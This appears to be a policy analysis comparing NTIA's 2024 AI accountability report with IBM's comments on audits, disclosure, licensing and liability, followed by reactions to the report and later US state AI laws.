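Goodman, the report's principal author, described accountability as a chain. Companies produce information about an AI system, through documents, disclosures and access for outsiders. Evaluators use the information to test or audit the system. Regulators, courts and customers then act on the results.

In the example of the delivery company that uses a model to choose drivers, the developer might explain what data it trained the model on. An auditor could then look for groups missing from the data and test whether the model rejects them more often. The findings could lead a regulator to fine the company, a rejected applicant to sue it, or other employers to choose a different product. If nobody can do any of these things, the developer's disclosure changes little.

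NTIA made eight recommendations, three on guidance, two on support and three on requirements. For guidance, it said federal agencies should work with outside groups on guidelines for audits and auditors, on standard disclosures, and on how liability law applies to AI. For support, it recommended providing staff, data and computing power for evaluating AI, and supporting research into better tests. For requirements, it said agencies should require independent evaluation of high-risk AI, the government should build expertise that serves every sector, and government contractors and grant recipients should follow sound AI practices.

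The report recommends only that agencies require evaluations "as needed," and some agencies would first need new legal powers to do so. NTIA (2024) left "as needed" out of its press release, which called on agencies to require audits and inspections of high-risk AI.

### What IBM told NTIA

Goodman cited IBM's comment by name in two footnotes. The longer footnote quotes page 3 of the comment, where IBM wrote that every organization deploying an AI system should begin with "an initial high-level assessment of the technology's potential for harm." For high-risk uses, IBM wanted companies to document the assessment in detail, make it auditable and keep it for a minimum period.

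This is almost the same procedure as in IBM's 2020 paper, including the factors a company should consider, so IBM did bring its earlier plan to NTIA. But in the 2020 paper, every company that provides or owns an AI system would do the first assessment, while in the quoted passage, companies that deploy one would do it. That change would suit a company that mainly sells AI to others. However, the quotation omits some of IBM's text, which may have covered developers.

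The other footnote cites page 4 of IBM's comment, without quoting it, to support the view that providing information about a system should be "standard" for any AI offering. Montgomery had taken a similar position in the Senate, where she did not limit a developer's disclosure duty to high-risk uses.

Neither footnote concerns licensing, so it is still unclear whether IBM raised the subject with NTIA. Goodman named OpenAI, Microsoft and the Center for AI Safety among the supporters of licensing or close review before release, and several start-up and research groups among the opponents. She did not list IBM on either side. But she also omitted IBM from the twenty or so commenters she cited in favor of matching duties to risk, a position IBM had advocated since 2020, so its absence from a list is weak evidence of its views.

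A third footnote might refer to IBM. It quotes an unnamed commenter who wanted any AI legislation to be risk-based and to require disclosure for systems that interact with consumers. IBM had publicly asked for both, but other companies held the same views.

### Risky uses and capable models

Commenters had disagreed about whether to give extra scrutiny to risky uses, as IBM wanted, or to the most capable models. Goodman saw merit in both and concluded that tiers could match a company's obligations to a system's "risks and capabilities."

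The Biden administration was already trying both approaches, basing some rules on how AI is used and others on the model itself. The White House budget office had drafted guidance for federal agencies that listed uses presumed to affect rights or safety, with exemptions for particular circumstances. Goodman called this a promising way to sort AI systems in general, and it is close to the official guidance Montgomery had requested. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required developers of certain models more capable than any yet released to give the government information about them, regardless of how customers would use them.

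On the whole, NTIA leaned toward IBM's view. Goodman acknowledged that high risk is hard to define outside a specific use, and she wanted agencies to judge risk by how and where people deploy a system. Yet the recommendation on required evaluations covers "high-risk AI model classes and systems" without explaining how an agency would rate a class of models with thousands of possible uses.

The Alignment Research Center had argued to NTIA that models should be tested beyond their intended uses, including by fine-tuning them and combining them with widely available tools. Testers would need as much access as someone who had stolen the model, because a thief could do the same. An architecture firm that uses a model to summarize meetings would have no reason to run such tests, so its impact assessment would miss any dangers they would reveal.

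NTIA also went further than IBM on regulators. It agreed that agencies with experience in health, finance or transportation should handle AI in those fields. But Goodman found that some of these agencies lacked the expertise to do so, and that foundation models create risks in many sectors at once. She wanted some part of the government to set common baseline requirements, keep registries of high-risk systems and harmful incidents, and give the sector agencies technical and legal help. She left open whether a new body or an existing one should do this. The plan resembles Google's hub-and-spoke proposal, except that NTIA's hub might also review and certify some models before release.

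### Evaluation by outsiders

Goodman quoted IBM in support of self-assessment but argued that it was unlikely to be enough. She accepted that companies have better access to their own systems and that internal evaluation was more mature than outside auditing. But companies often keep the results private, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software was a clear conflict of interest.

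NTIA considered BSA's proposal to require internal impact assessments instead of outside audits, but recommended that agencies require outside audits of designated high-risk systems where they have the authority. This went further than IBM's request for records that an outsider could audit.

The simplest audit checks a company's own claims. If a developer advertises that its hiring model is equally accurate for men and women, the auditor tests whether that is true. The answer is often close to a yes or no, and consumer protection law already penalizes false claims. But a company could pass such an audit by claiming very little, so Goodman also wanted auditors to apply their own criteria, such as how far the company had reduced the risks, whether its data was good enough, and whether someone outside the project had the power to review it.

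Business groups had objected that AI auditing lacked standards. Goodman agreed, and noted that the main international standards bodies usually take about three years to produce one. Many standards also define how to measure a risk but not how much of it is acceptable. An auditor might find that a hiring system rejects qualified women slightly more often than qualified men, but be unable to tell from the standard whether the system passes. NTIA thought laws or regulations had to set such limits. This is also a problem for IBM's plan, which called for companies to test for bias by following agreed standards.

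NTIA concluded that the government might have to delay some audit requirements, but that requiring audits would help the field mature. The history of financial auditing gives this some support. According to the accounting firm PwC, public companies were first required to have audits after the stock market crash of 1929. A profession grew up around that requirement, but Congress did not create a board to oversee auditors until 2002, after the collapse of Enron.

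The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had raised the other main objection, which was cost. Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, said audits cost little compared with developing AI. Goodman suggested several ways to save money, including sharing standards across sectors and building on companies' own assessments. Auditors could also run specific queries on a company's data without receiving all of it.

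Keeping auditors independent would be harder. An auditor may go easy on a company that pays its fees, and some commenters wanted AI auditors to follow the same strict independence rules as financial auditors. But few people were qualified to audit AI in 2023, and many of them had ties to the industry, so stricter rules would have left even fewer eligible, at least at first.

### Certification and licensing

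A voluntary certificate from an independent body helps buyers choose, as the Energy Star label does for refrigerators, but a certificate required before a company releases a system amounts to a license.

Goodman thought it impractical to require certification for all AI systems. She reported that some commenters strongly supported licensing high-risk foundation models, but that there was also concern that licensing would protect established companies from competition. Imbue, then called Generally Intelligent, had told NTIA that licensing "at this stage" would make it much harder for new companies to develop AI, and that other policies could achieve the same goals. The International Center for Law & Economics warned that a developer might have to wait for permission even to correct an error in a product already in use.

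In its executive summary, NTIA said that high-risk systems should "in some circumstances" face mandatory independent evaluation or certification, for some of them before release. But in the full recommendation, it asked only for "additional consideration" of whether certification before release was necessary. Goodman saw some benefit in the delay such a requirement would cause, because it would give auditors and regulators time to catch up. None of the eight recommendations uses the word "licensing", but NTIA itself described mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. It therefore left open a policy at odds with IBM's public arguments.

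Some commenters recommended the Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices as a model. The agency exempts most low-risk devices from review before sale, requires advance notice of most medium-risk devices, and requires approval for most high-risk ones. These rules match duties to risk, as IBM wanted, but still require a permit for the most dangerous products. Risk-based regulation can therefore include licensing, at least for a finished product with a known purpose.

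### Disclosure and liability

IBM's and NTIA's positions were closest on disclosure. Montgomery had compared IBM's factsheets to nutrition labels, and NTIA recommended standard disclosures that might take the form of such labels.

Goodman showed why voluntary disclosure was hard to use. Meta had listed the sources of training data for its first LLaMA model, with a percentage for each, but for Llama 2 it described only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size or how it had assembled the training data. The BigScience project did publish a detailed account of the data behind its BLOOMZ model. A business comparing these models could not easily tell whether a developer was withholding a fact or did not know it.

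NTIA also agreed with IBM that companies should keep their records for a minimum period. It wanted them to keep documents while a system was in development or use and for some years afterward, but did not say how many. Commenters had suggested anything from three years to at least seven.

Like IBM, NTIA expected courts to clarify much of liability law, but it also saw a role for agencies and legislatures. IBM opposed letting people sue over breaches of new AI rules, and NTIA did not say whether they should be able to. But Goodman thought that better information would help people bring cases under existing law. She also suggested that certification could give companies some protection from liability if legislators allowed it, an idea close to one in IBM's 2020 paper. The report's recommendations do not include IBM's request for federal law to override state laws.

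### Reactions and the question of influence

Groups that preferred voluntary measures criticized the call for audits. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued that businesses should be hiring AI developers and engineers, not more auditors and lawyers. She thought voluntary frameworks could adapt better to a changing technology. Her center had told NTIA that regulators should focus on the companies that deploy algorithms rather than on developers. The center shared IBM's emphasis on how AI is used, but IBM had accepted that high-risk uses needed some legal duties.

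Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a nonprofit that had asked NTIA for mandatory accountability rules, was more hopeful. She said in Nextgov's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* that the advice could influence how agencies carried out Biden's executive order. She also cautioned that accountability required social science, public involvement and regulation as well as technical solutions.

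NTIA agreed with IBM on several points, but this does not show that IBM persuaded it. NTIA had asked how measures should vary with risk before IBM filed its comment, and many other commenters gave a similar answer. NTIA's citations of IBM are also weak evidence of influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where agencies cited public comments, they did not change the binding text of the rule. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, which Love explained as a way to build a record that would hold up in court. NTIA was not writing a rule and had less need of such a record, but it did quote IBM on self-assessment before recommending something stricter.

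Tran and colleagues also tested the worry that companies win over regulators by supplying most of the technical evidence. They analyzed 2,664 comments from 40 federal AI consultations and found that businesses offered less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is evidence against that form of influence, but companies can also reach officials in other ways, and NTIA met with many interested parties while preparing its report.

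### After January 2025

NTIA had tied its advice closely to Executive Order 14110. Goodman called the recommendations a natural next step after the order, and counted on the order's instructions to NIST for much of the work on testing and audits. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. NTIA's report had no legal force, so its recommendations then depended on an administration that had rejected the policy behind them.

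States passed laws of both kinds. As originally enacted in May 2024, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. It required deployers to conduct impact assessments, left enforcement to the state's attorney general and did not allow private lawsuits. IBM had asked Congress for much the same combination. Colorado's legislators later postponed the law.

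California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, instead applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the cutoff Anthropic had suggested to NTIA for registration. These developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, but none of them needs a license. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Companies could therefore face different duties in different states, which IBM had wanted federal law to prevent.
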